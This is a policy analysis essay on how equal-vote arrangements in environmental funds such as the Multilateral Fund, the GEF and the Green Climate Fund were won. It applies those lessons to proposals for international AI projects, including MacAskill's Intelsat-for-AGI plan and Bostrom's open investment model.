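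The Multilateral Fund's recipients won terms for small firms and twice-converted factories, and those terms are probably the best evidence that equal votes have affected how much money reaches a factory. Because donors could not outvote them, recipients could refuse rates they thought too low, although nobody knows what rates the donors would have set alone.

At the Green Climate Fund, recipients wanted "direct access", which lets an institution in their own country receive money without going through an international agency. They also wanted more money for adaptation, such as sea walls. Donors have more reason to pay for emissions cuts, because those benefit everyone, while a sea wall protects the country that builds it.

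Both demands were in the instructions to the Transitional Committee, the group of governments that designed the fund. The committee was told to find ways of managing the money that included direct access and aimed for a balance between adaptation and cutting emissions (Brookings, 2016). These instructions came before the board existed, so its equal votes cannot have produced them. Developing countries probably won their board seats and the policies in the same negotiation, because they were in a strong position at the time. The seats may still have helped them defend the policies later.

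### Control through money

Graham and Serdaru (2020) explain in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* how donors can keep control of a fund without controlling its votes. Rich states want influence that matches their contributions. At development banks, where members accept that larger shareholders should have more say, they can get it through weighted votes. In the UN system, where members expect equality, they try to get it through loose earmarking rules, which let each donor specify how the fund may use its contribution.

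Graham and Serdaru tested this on climate funds. They found weighted voting at funds associated with development banks, and at funds within the UN system they found rich states seeking rules that let donors earmark their contributions. Suppose a fund whose board gives donors and recipients equal votes receives $10 billion, of which donors have earmarked $7 billion for solar power. Recipients then have an equal say over how to divide the other $3 billion, but their say over the $7 billion is limited to which solar projects it funds.

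The two parity boards have limited this kind of control. Projects that the Multilateral Fund's donors arrange directly still need the usual approval, and at the Green Climate Fund a single developing-country member could block a policy letting donors earmark money by region or sector. Graham and Serdaru's argument helps explain why these limits matter so much, since without them donors could keep the equal board but take most decisions away from it.

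Donors can also apply pressure without any special rule, by pledging less, paying late, or making their next pledge depend on a change they want, as some did in 2019 over the Green Climate Fund's voting procedure. The GEF is especially exposed because it gives its money away and has to go back to its donors every four years. The World Bank's main lending arm, by contrast, can sell bonds and charge interest on its loans.

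Donors can also move their money to another fund. The Congressional Research Service's *International Environmental Financing* describes the GEF's future as up to donor countries, which could strengthen it or replace it with other arrangements. A donor that dislikes the Green Climate Fund's equal board can give to a climate fund at a development bank, where Graham and Serdaru found weighted votes.

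At the GEF, donors discuss the fund's priorities at the same meetings where they decide its size. The meetings were once closed to everyone else, though recipients were later allowed to attend as observers. In the talks for 2010 to 2014, GEF staff proposed spending $785 million on degraded land, which recipients had long waited for the GEF to support. The donors settled on $400 million, and the Council approved it. Recipients could have refused, but they would have been rejecting the donors' plan for money the donors had not yet paid.

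### The allocation system of 2005

Recipient countries had a veto over the GEF's Resource Allocation Framework and a strong reason to use it. Devex's *GEF adopts reforms to boost donor confidence* (2005) describes a plan to link a country's grants to the global environmental benefits it could produce and to its record on transparency and good governance. A country with a rare forest and a corrupt government could therefore lose money to a better-run country with less to protect. The GEF hoped the change would attract more donor support.

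The United States, Britain and France had pushed for the system since 2002 or 2003. Many recipients opposed it, as did Germany and the Netherlands. Roughly 70 countries voting no could have defeated it, and the GEF had far more recipients than that. According to Marcoux and colleagues, the Council came "to the brink" of a vote and then adopted the system by consensus. They attribute this to the three governments' threat to withdraw contributions from the next replenishment.

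A veto should be most useful against this kind of new condition. But because of the threat, recipients who blocked the new system would have kept the old rules with less money to spend under them. Their votes were therefore of little use once they believed the threat.

The case supports Graham and Serdaru's general point that funding can give donors control that votes do not, but it fits their theory of substitution less well. The three governments changed how the fund would divide everyone's money instead of earmarking their own contributions. They also were not making up for a lack of voting power, since the GEF already counts votes by contribution. Their votes could only have helped them block a proposal, so they needed the threat to withhold money to get one adopted against so much opposition.

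Germany and the Netherlands, both donors to the fund, sided with the recipients, but the coalition still gave way. A recipient government therefore can't assume that friendly donors will protect it unless they are prepared to replace the money that others threaten to withdraw.

It is less clear that the system moved money away from badly governed countries. Marcoux and colleagues found that the penalty for corruption was about twice as large in 2003 to 2008 as in the whole period after 1995, but the estimate is imprecise and the shorter period began before the system existed. For the years after 2005 alone, they found a penalty in only some versions of their analysis.

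Some also dispute whether donors should set such conditions at all. *Rethinking governance in international climate finance*, from the Stockholm Environment Institute, finds that governance reforms tied to development money have a poor record because global organizations did not understand how informal power works in the countries they were trying to reform. It argues that climate finance, unlike development aid, is compensation for harm, and that recipients should control how it is allocated. A donor government that has to explain its spending to taxpayers will find recipient control hard to accept.

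The GEF later adopted a new formula, the System for Transparent Allocation of Resources. The British government, one of the original system's sponsors, praised it in its 2013 Multilateral Aid Review update and reported significant progress on "country ownership", meaning recipients' control over work in their countries. Donors and the GEF still discuss the formula when they negotiate new funding. GEF (2025), a policy paper for the latest round, has a chapter on it that includes support for countries with special needs.

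### The American withdrawal

A donor can also leave a fund. The United States cancelled about $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund in February 2025 and left the fund in January 2026, as Argus Media's *US exits UN climate change bodies, climate fund* (2026) reports.

The loss did not immediately stop the fund's work. According to Green Climate Fund (2026), the board approved a record $3.26 billion of new projects in 2025, and the fund already had the money for everything it had approved. The cancelled pledges would have paid for about fifteen more months of approvals at that rate, so the loss should mainly affect later projects.

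The withdrawal also left the balance of seats unchanged. The other developed countries were to choose a replacement for the American member, which would keep the board at twelve members from each side. So when a contributor leaves a parity board, the fund loses a source of money, but the contributor's side keeps the seat.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026) cites the decision to leave the UN climate convention and says that the fund no longer fits the administration's priorities on energy. It does not cite equal voting, although the board had outvoted its U.S. member over a loan to China in 2019 and a food programme in East Africa in 2024. The United States would have lost its seat anyway by leaving the convention, since only members of the convention can be represented on the board.

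The wider pattern also suggests that voting rules were not why the United States left the Green Climate Fund. It left 66 organizations at once, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and has no grants to distribute. Yet it kept its place for 2026 on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, where recipients also hold half the seats, and in July it was still arguing with Cuba about that fund's money. When it made its first pledge to the Green Climate Fund, the board was already equally divided between donors and recipients. That division stayed the same between the pledge and the withdrawal, while US domestic politics changed.

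Equal voting may still have made it easier for the United States to leave the fund, where it gave up only one seat out of 24. It stayed in the World Bank, where leaving would have meant giving up a veto over changes to the lending arm's charter. The two institutions differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much, but a government that already dislikes a fund's purpose has less reason to stay if it has little control over what the fund does.

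### Smaller pledges in 2026

Governments have also cut the Multilateral Fund's budget. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the budget for 2024–2026 as a record $965 million, which is consistent with the "just shy of USD 1 billion" in IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The $695 million they agreed on for 2027–2029 is 28 percent less.

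Just over half of the new total is new money. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) and allAfrica both report $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier funding. Both are press accounts, not the text of the decision, though EcoPortal links to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's page on the meeting. The 28 percent fall compares totals, so governments' new contributions may have fallen by more or less than that, depending on how much carried-over money the earlier budget included.

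The gap is larger when measured against need. The whole package covers 57 percent of the technical panel's lower estimate of $1.23 billion and 41 percent of its higher estimate of $1.692 billion. The new contributions alone cover 29 and 21 percent. According to allAfrica, the panel expects needs to remain above $1 billion in 2030–2032 and fall to between $600 million and $700 million in 2033–2035. That later range is roughly what the fund has received for its next three years.

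Recipients had more say in this round than they have in GEF rounds. In November 2025 all the treaty's members, not only the contributors, adopted the terms for the panel's study (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The following July, delegates asked the panel to do more work on its cost estimates, including the needs of countries that use very little HFC, according to IISD. The full membership then had to agree on the total. EcoPortal reports that many delegates complained it was less than countries needed but accepted it. If they had blocked the decision, they would have had only the leftover money until contributors offered more.

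The GEF is a useful comparison because contributors' votes there depend on how much they have paid. If donors were cutting the Multilateral Fund because they disliked equal voting, the GEF's funding should have fallen noticeably less. GEF's *Countries pledge $3.9 billion to Global Environment Facility towards ambitious ninth replenishment* (2026) announced the first pledges for the four years from July 2026. The previous round was worth $5.33 billion, so the initial fall was about 27 percent, close to the Multilateral Fund's. The GEF expected further pledges by the end of May, which would have reduced the fall.

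Two funds with different voting rules therefore had weaker rounds in the same year, which suggests a common cause. Before the Multilateral Fund's talks, allAfrica reported concern about financial pressure on governments and international bodies. *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition* (2026), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also mentions strained public budgets and economic uncertainty. The Multilateral Fund's history supports the same conclusion, since its committee was also split equally between donors and recipients in 2023, when governments agreed on the record budget.

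This comparison is too rough to rule out a smaller effect. It covers only two funds in one year, and donors do not completely control the GEF, because recipients can block decisions there as well.

Equal control may also have indirectly reduced new contributions to the Multilateral Fund. The committee did not agree on how much to pay manufacturers for giving up HFCs until December 2024, a year into the three-year budget. Some of the $335 million may have gone unspent because factories were waiting for those rates. Recipients won better terms through the long negotiation, but if the delay left money unspent, contributors could cite that balance when they offered less.

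## Why did donors accept equal votes, and what could non-contributing states bargain with over AI?

In 1990 and again in 1994, the richest governments agreed to share control of a fund with countries that paid little or nothing, although governments usually expect to control what they pay for. They agreed because they needed those countries' cooperation. In 1990, they needed China and India to stop making CFCs to protect the ozone layer. In 1994, they needed developing countries to accept the GEF as the channel for money under two new treaties on climate and biodiversity. Outsiders' chances of winning votes over an AI advisor depend on whether its owners would need anything comparable from them.

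### China, India and the ozone treaty

In the mid-1980s India made less than half a percent of the world's CFCs, and it sent only an observer to the 1987 conference that adopted the ozone treaty. *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues* (Rajan, 1994) describes how such a small producer became a serious problem for the rich countries. By 1989 Indian factories made about 7,000 tons a year and had the capacity for 15,000. Indians were buying more refrigerators, and South Korea was interested in India's surplus CFCs. China had a huge home market. If the rich countries closed their plants while India and China expanded production, the ozone layer would keep thinning.

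At a conference in London in March 1989, both countries refused to join the treaty. They wanted the rich countries to pay for the switch to substitutes. India later estimated that its own switch would cost $2 billion. Its environment minister, Z.A. Ansari, told the conference that such payments were not charity, and cited the principle that the polluter pays.

In Geneva in early March 1990, almost four months before the London meeting that created the fund, the contributors accepted a balanced committee, with equal votes for donors and recipients. Rajan thinks they mainly wanted every developing country to join the treaty, but he gives three other reasons. All the money would go to developing countries, so it made sense to hear their views on spending it. A balanced committee also avoided a fight over one state, one vote, which would have given developing countries a majority. The contributors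 also still expected every country to pay something, a demand they dropped in May with so little argument that India's delegates were surprised.

Later that March, European delegates asked the Indians about press reports that an Indian firm would build a CFC plant in Iraq. The Indians replied that this showed how urgently everyone needed an agreement, and the Europeans seem to have taken the reply as a threat. But the Indian delegates had known nothing about the contract, which other ministries had approved, and they worried privately about the damage to India's reputation. India gained bargaining power from what its companies might do, even without its negotiators planning it.

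The United States tried to reverse the concession. In May it proposed running the fund inside the World Bank with no new money, because the White House feared that a separate ozone fund would lead to similar demands over global warming. Every other delegation that spoke opposed the proposal. American politicians and the companies that made CFCs also thought the fund was a small price for the developing countries' cooperation, and Margaret Thatcher appealed personally to President Bush. The United States gave way shortly before the London meeting. At the meeting, it asked for votes weighted by contribution, and the other governments quickly refused.

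They set the fund at $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to follow when more countries joined, particularly India and China. A third of the money depended mainly on whether those two countries joined. At that point only 26 of the 130 Article 5 countries had joined.

Dialogue Earth describes the result as a plan in which rich countries would stop using CFCs sooner, developing countries would stop ten years after them, and the rich countries would pay into the fund. The study *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls the fund's equal voting "an almost revolutionary precedent" between rich and poor countries.

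It is harder to say how much equal voting influenced India and China to join. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* finds that access to the fund was a major reason for China's ratification, and Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the fund pivotal for developing countries generally. Both could be describing the effect of the fund's money rather than its voting rules. India also had reason to join because the treaty restricted trade with non-members. India had leverage, but Ansari's successor, Maneka Gandhi, did not expect it to last. She said after the London meeting that in a few years "we could have been forced to sign it without any concessions".

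Los Angeles Times (1990) explained the agreement differently, saying that practical substitutes for CFCs were nearly ready. This better explains why a stricter treaty was affordable than why donors accepted equal votes. But it does suggest that the contributors could be generous. They were sharing control of at most $240 million, and their own chemical companies expected to profit from solving the problem.

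The contributors gave developing countries half the votes over the money but no control over the technology. Developing countries wanted a guarantee that Western companies would hand over the know-how for making the substitutes. The contributors answered that the patents belonged to the companies, and promised only to take "every practicable step" to see the know-how transferred on fair terms.

### A fund that needed an endorsement

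The GEF began as a proposal by the French finance ministry, and 27 delegations, nine of them from developing countries, agreed on its pilot phase in 1990. *Restructuring the Global Environment Facility* (Sjoberg 1999), a history published by the fund, explains why the contributors had to reopen the arrangement almost at once. Governments were negotiating treaties on climate and biodiversity, and each treaty needed a way to pay for what developing countries would have to do. Developing countries wanted a separate fund under each treaty, where they would be the majority, but the contributors wanted to use the GEF.

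Contributors could refuse to pay into new funds, and developing countries could refuse to accept the existing one, the Global Environment Facility (GEF). In May 1992 the climate negotiators chose the GEF, but only for an interim period and on condition that it be "appropriately restructured and its membership made universal". The biodiversity negotiators attached similar conditions two weeks later.

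The developing countries were less united than this suggests. When ministers from 55 of them met in Kuala Lumpur that April, most opposed the GEF, but Mexico, Venezuela and Colombia said publicly that it could do the job. Developing countries also needed the GEF more after the Rio Earth Summit in June. Rich countries had talked at the summit about providing new money through several channels, but by the end of the year only the GEF was left.

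In December 1992 the participants abolished the minimum membership payment of about $5.6 million. Malaysia's UN ambassador, Razali Ismail, suggested settling disputes as the Multilateral Fund did, with donors and recipients each holding half the votes. The United States had declared in London that the Multilateral Fund's financial terms set no precedent, but within three years developing countries were citing the fund's voting rule as a precedent.

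The developing countries had been asking for a simple or qualified majority of countries, but the following May they accepted a double majority because they saw that donors would pay more if paying brought votes. The amount raised still disappointed them. Contributors had discussed raising between $2.8 billion and $4.2 billion, but the United States could find only about $100 million a year, France and Germany tied their shares to the American one, and the total fell to $2 billion. The developing countries had said that their cooperation depended on a large sum, but they accepted the smaller one.

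By the Cartagena meeting in December 1993, the two sides were arguing about percentages. Developing countries wanted a simple majority in each count, and the contributors wanted between 60 and 75 percent. According to a rumour at the meeting, one rich country had listed how much it would cut its contribution for each percentage point it lost. The talks failed, mainly over who should chair the Council. Governments agreed in Geneva in March 1994 on a threshold of 60 percent, the bottom of the contributors' range.

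The developing countries also kept some of their leverage after the deal. The GEF's charter calls its role under both treaties interim and requires it to follow the policies, priorities and eligibility rules that the treaties' members decide. If the GEF ignored these, the members could in principle look for another fund, but they would have to persuade the same contributors to pay for it.

### Did the contributors concede only what they had to?

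Both cases fit the argument that contributors share votes when they need non-contributors to take part. Jakobeit makes a version of this argument. By the late 1980s, developing countries knew that nobody could protect tropical species or limit future emissions without them, and they bargained more confidently than they had over their debts. They had no comparable role in 1944, when the United States dominated the design of the World Bank and the IMF, and both institutions tied votes to financial contributions.

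Two successes and one contrasting case are a weak test. Rajan also warns against seeing the developing countries as hard bargainers who treated the environment as something to trade. India thought that ozone loss would harm it too, and it cared about its reputation. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls that treaty's record "remarkably particular", which is a reason not to draw a general rule from it.

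The Green Climate Fund is a harder case for the argument. Developing countries hold half of its board, but the contributors needed most of them much less. China and India matter to the climate as they did to the ozone layer, but Chad and Liberia emit almost nothing. The contributors had also received a dated promise in return in London, whereas developing countries were offering only voluntary action on emissions when governments launched the Green Climate Fund in 2010.

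The argument that climate finance is compensation for harm, and that recipients should therefore control it, may help explain why donors accepted equal votes, but it is doubtful that it persuaded them on its merits. Ansari had said much the same about ozone twenty years earlier, in 1989, and Rajan thinks the contributors disliked the idea of compensation so much that they at first resisted being the only ones to pay.

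Where governments negotiated probably mattered more. They created the Green Climate Fund under the climate convention, which works by consensus, so the rich countries could not set it up there without the poor countries' agreement. By then, governments had also run the Multilateral Fund with equal votes for almost two decades. A state may therefore win votes without being able to undo anything, if the founders want the approval of a body it belongs to. This is discouraging for the AI case, because five rich states could found a consortium by signing an agreement among themselves.

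### What could outsiders withhold from an AI consortium?

In the imaginary consortium, five states pay for the advisor and fifteen do not. The table lists six things the fifteen might withhold.

| Leverage | Who holds it | Is one state enough? | Once the advisor works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with limits on rival AI | States able to build or host a rival system | Yes, if it is capable | Lasts while the members want limits |
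| Minerals | China above all; Congo for cobalt | Only a dominant producer | Weakens as members find substitutes |
| Energy and data-centre sites | States with cheap spare power, such as those in the Gulf | Only if the members depend on its site | Strengthens for a host, disappears for the rest |
| Data | Every state, for its own records | Yes, for data nobody else has | Lasts only for new data |
| Markets | Large countries such as India and Brazil | Only a large one | Weakens as buyers come to need the answers |
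| Recognition | All states | No | May strengthen |

Compliance with limits on AI is the closest equivalent to the CFC plants as a bargaining tool. Suppose the five want nobody to train a more powerful system outside their control, because a rival might build an agent instead of an advisor. A state that refused the limit could undo the policy for everyone, as India could have done with CFCs. It wouldn't need its own AI company, since it could let a foreign one build there. But CFCs were an old technology that India could make without help, while an advanced AI system needs chips that only a few countries can supply. Most of the fifteen couldn't make the threat credible today, though more could as computing gets cheaper and methods spread. The threat would only give them leverage if the members wanted to limit what others build.

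Minerals gave China considerable leverage in 2025. In April it began to require licences for exports of several rare earth metals and magnets, and some foreign car factories soon ran short. In October it announced wider controls, then suspended them for a year in a deal that also relaxed American tariffs and technology restrictions. However, China is unlikely to be one of the fifteen, since it can build advanced AI itself. The Democratic Republic of Congo, a likelier member, mines most of the world's cobalt. In 2025 it suspended exports, then replaced the suspension with quotas. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, a data centre that already has its chips would run for years without a new shipment, and the members could ask the advisor how to do without the mineral.

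A country with cheap electricity has little bargaining power before construction starts, because other countries will compete to host the data centers. It gains more once the members have spent billions of dollars there and cannot move the buildings. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Anyone who comes to rely on such a site has to take the host's views into account. A cautious consortium would foresee this and run the advisor in its members' own countries, even at a higher cost.

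Companies have already collected most public text, and no government can take back what a model has learned, but governments can still withhold new data. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu virus samples with the World Health Organization because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. Four years later the organization's members agreed on a system that exchanged samples for a share of vaccines and other benefits. A single developing country had started this by withholding something nobody else could replace. Indonesia won access rather than votes, and countries that bargain with medical or crop records may also be more likely to get access than votes.

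Access to their markets gives non-contributing states leverage only if the consortium sells answers. A company that had borrowed heavily to build an advisor would worry about losing India's customers, but a consortium funded by five treasuries might not. If the advisor were as good as its builders hoped, a country that boycotted it would mostly hurt itself, because its farmers would go without the crop advice their competitors abroad received.

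Some of the advisor's answers are useful only if people outside the consortium believe them. That gives non-contributing states a reason to bargain with recognition, even though it looks the weakest of the six because the advisor works equally well without it. Suppose the advisor concludes that a pandemic began in a particular country's laboratory, or that a state is secretly training a forbidden system. If five rich states own the advisor and nobody else can check how they asked the question, the accused government will dismiss the answer and its allies will agree. The members would then have good reason to want outsiders involved, and more reason as the advisor improved, because it would produce more important answers that outsiders needed to believe.

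To use this leverage, the outsiders would need a forum where the members wanted their approval, as the contributors did at the 1992 treaty talks. The United Nations could be one. Its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue in August 2025, but neither can grant anything that a consortium would urgently need. States could change this by writing an AI treaty that gave an advisor an official task, such as judging whether countries were keeping to agreed limits, and by making its appointment conditional on shared control.

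### Could the owners manage without everyone else?

The owners might reply that they need none of these things. American companies design most of the leading AI chips and many of the leading models. Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. With a few allies, the United States could build an advisor without anyone else's permission.

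These countries also have leverage. In January 2025 the outgoing American administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups and capped how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Its successor announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but a consortium could revive the idea and sell chips only to states that accepted its limits. The ozone treaty put similar pressure on India by restricting trade with non-members. The contributors of 1990 combined that threat with the offer, but owners with a stronger threat might see no need for the offer.

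The advisor's owners would still face some risks that chips cannot remove. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copied them could skip the enormous cost of training, although running the model would still take a lot of computing power. The owners would want other governments to arrest thieves and shut down stolen copies. A government with no share in the advisor would have less reason to help and might prefer its own copy.

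Outsiders could also support a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American reasoning models of the time, despite American limits on the chips it could buy. If China or another power built a second advisor and offered better terms, a state that the first consortium had turned away could provide its data, minerals and sites to the rival instead. Having a choice between the two would improve that state's bargaining position more than any single item in the table. States that felt threatened enough might attack the consortium's networks or the power stations that supplied it.

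These dangers give the owners a reason to satisfy the states that could cause them, but not to give every state a vote. If three of the fifteen non-contributing states could shelter a stolen model or join a rival, the five contributors could admit those three and leave out the other twelve. That would remove most of the risk, and the contributors would concede less than they would with a parity board.

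Something similar could have happened in 1990, since India and China worried the contributors most. The smaller countries got seats partly because the larger ones needed them. India was outside the treaty, and after some rich countries objected to its amendments, it could no longer propose any in its own name and had to ask Mexico, a member, to present them. In April 1990 it invited 17 other developing countries to New Delhi to agree on a common position, including that a balanced committee should run the fund. India and China also kept in close touch about whether to join. In negotiations over AI, a large country would need its smaller neighbours only if the decision lay with a body where their votes counted. Otherwise it could make a private deal.

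Non-contributing states would also be asking for more than India did, because votes over an advisor would give them a share of control over the technology itself. In 1990, contributors refused to give up control of technology even to countries whose cooperation they badly wanted, and an advisor would be worth far more than refrigerant patents.

But timing could help them. China and India ended legal CFC production years ago and can no longer threaten the ozone layer as they could in 1990, but developing countries still hold half the seats on the Multilateral Fund's committee. Countries can keep votes after losing the leverage that won them if the founding rules make those votes hard to remove. The fifteen would therefore do best to bargain before the advisor is finished, while its builders may still need their minerals, sites or signatures and neither side knows how much the votes will be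 worth.

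## What voice do current proposals for international AI projects give to states that do not pay?

No published plan for a jointly owned AI appears to give a real vote to states that pay nothing. The most detailed plan instead offers them a share of the profits and access to the models. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it in January 2026 for the research organisation Forethought and modelled it on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite network. His plan is for AGI, which could act as well as answer questions, but the founders of an advisor would also have to decide who votes and who benefits.

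### An Intelsat for AGI

Nine countries would found MacAskill's project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries could join later by buying a stake. Companies could also invest but would not get votes. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

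Votes would be allocated by share of equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the eight other founders a combined 15 percent. Later members and companies could buy another 23 percent. The last 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population.

Only countries that provide more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. In a project of that size, a seat would cost more than $10 billion, roughly Togo's annual GDP.

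Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The table assumes that all the equity carries votes and that the eight smaller founders own equal amounts.

| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
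|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone except four small founders | 92.5% | 5 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| The nine founders, with everyone else opposed | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes | Passes |

In the last row, the rest of the world has bought all the equity on sale but still cannot block a major decision, because it holds 33 percent of the votes and would need slightly more than a third. If companies bought some of that equity, the rest of the world would have fewer votes.

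This is a double majority, but the GEF counts all 186 of its members while MacAskill counts only the founders. The draft treaty attached to the Forethought plan leaves out the founders' count, so under it the four small founders in the third row could not block anything either.

It is also unclear whether the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. The plan ties votes to equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries may not be members. Togo would own about 0.03 percent of the project, so it would have little influence even with votes. The money might matter more to Togo, which would receive roughly $300 million if the project paid out $1 trillion in profits in a year.

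Countries in good standing would also get cheap but restricted access to the models and the right to trade in AI products. The members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of any resources that AI made valuable. In return, a country must not attack the members, and must get permission before training a large model. The draft sets the threshold at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, which the project could change later. A country that lost its good standing would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade.

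### MacAskill's reasons, and some doubts

MacAskill chose these terms mainly because he thinks the United States might accept them. He expects the country to dominate AI if there is no international project, so he looks for an arrangement it would prefer to acting alone. He concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but harder to set up and liable to stall in the Security Council.

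He also wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The founders would place half the data centres outside the United States, and each founding government would have a switch that could shut them down. They would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among themselves, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.

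These safeguards limit what the United States could do with its 52 percent. They would help a non-contributing state whenever its interests matched those of the smaller founders, for instance if an American president tried to seize the project, but not in a dispute with all nine.

MacAskill proposes offering benefits to outsiders, partly because he thinks this is fair and partly to give them less reason to steal the model or race to build their own. The ozone treaty used a similar bargain, but its contributors in 1990 offered votes as well as money.

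Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is another version of the plan. In its footnotes, MacAskill doubts that the United States would tolerate the shutdown switches and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. He has also become less sure that the world needs such a project, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that companies will have enough commercial reason to make their systems safe. The main plan lists other drawbacks, including bureaucracy, leaks and the danger of concentrating so much power in one place.

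### What small states got from the original Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes the organisation that inspired the plan. In 1962 the United States passed a law to create a global satellite system. Within a month, the US government decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. It wanted weighted votes and expected developing countries to ask for one vote each. It also feared that the Soviet Union would delay any talks at the UN.

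The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement in 1964 that based votes on use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1 percent of the votes. New members could never hold more than 17 percent in total, and the Forethought report puts the lowest possible American share at 50.5 percent. These figures don't quite fit together, since reducing 60.1 by 17 percent gives 49.9. A starting share of about 61 percent would fit better.

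Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so the United States needed the support of at least some Europeans. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, an additional 8.5 percent was enough for certain decisions, including budgets and contracts. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

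The permanent agreement of 1973 was less favourable to the United States, capping its votes at 40 percent however much it used the satellites. It also created an Assembly in which every member state had one vote. A Board of Governors, whose membership depended on shares, handled daily management.

Developing countries had little say in Intelsat's original design but gained much from it. The likely alternative was a private network owned by the American telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve them because most traffic ran between the United States and Europe. The American government wanted influence in poor countries during the Cold War, so it pushed for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with cheaper ground stations. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969. Its rules also prohibited charging some countries more than others,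 so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor ones too.

These benefits lasted while the rich members had reasons to provide them. By the 1990s the Cold War was over, and competition had made Intelsat less useful to its richer members. Governments privatised it in 2001, and developing countries' equal votes in the Assembly did not prevent this.

MacAskill's plan is closer to the Intelsat of 1964 than to that of 1973, because it gives the United States a majority of the votes and has no assembly in which every state has an equal vote. It promises a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A similar promise was valuable to other countries in the 1960s because they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen their bargaining position. Forethought acknowledges that the American lead in AI might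 grow instead. Outsiders would then negotiate the permanent terms from a weaker position, because the project's owners would need them less.

### Influence for sale

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares. The companies would operate under the laws of their host country, probably the United States, whose government would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom's main objections to an Intelsat for AGI are that a new treaty organisation would protect foreign investors less well than existing property law and would take longer to start than companies would. He adds that private investors would have a personal reason to resist if the host government tried to seize the project.

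An investor's influence would depend on the number and class of their shares. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. The companies could let anyone buy Class A shares but restrict the other two classes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Suppose a company issues 90 Class A shares, nine Class B and one Class C. The Class A investors receive 90 percent of the profits but cast less than 8 percent of the votes, while the single Class C share carries 85 percent.

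A government that buys no shares gets no votes. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have "very little influence per person", but asks what the realistic alternative would be, noting that a purely American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from zero, when everyone has the same amount, to one, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American project, even if every American had an equal stake.

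Open investment would be less unequal than American nationalisation, but that is a low standard. Most of the improvement would go to people who can afford shares, and a farmer in Chad would probably own nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom suggests that charities, religious organisations or even a UN fund could buy shares for the poor. These bodies could then also vote on their behalf, provided somebody supplied the money.

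One of his technical suggestions would suit non-contributing states better than the shares would. To protect investors from confiscation, he proposes giving a group of countries cryptographic keys, which they would use to send regular signed messages to the data centres. The machines stop if too few messages arrive. If 30 countries held keys and the centres needed 11 messages, any 20 countries could halt the project by withholding theirs. The mechanism does not require countries with keys to be investors, so it could give states that pay nothing a collective veto. The veto would be very crude, because these states could switch off the advisor but could not make it answer their questions.

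### Are there any plans with equal blocs?

No plan from 2025 or 2026 appears to divide votes over an AI system equally between paying and non-paying states, or to copy the GEF's double weighted majority. Some proposals move away from votes based on money, but they concern other kinds of bodies.

Of the current proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the most unequal formal rules. Its Executive Council would initially consist of only the United States and China. They would decide by consensus, so nothing would change if they disagreed. They could invite other parties of their choice to their discussions. These rules would exclude most contributors as well as states that do not pay, because they reflect who could build superintelligence rather than who pays.

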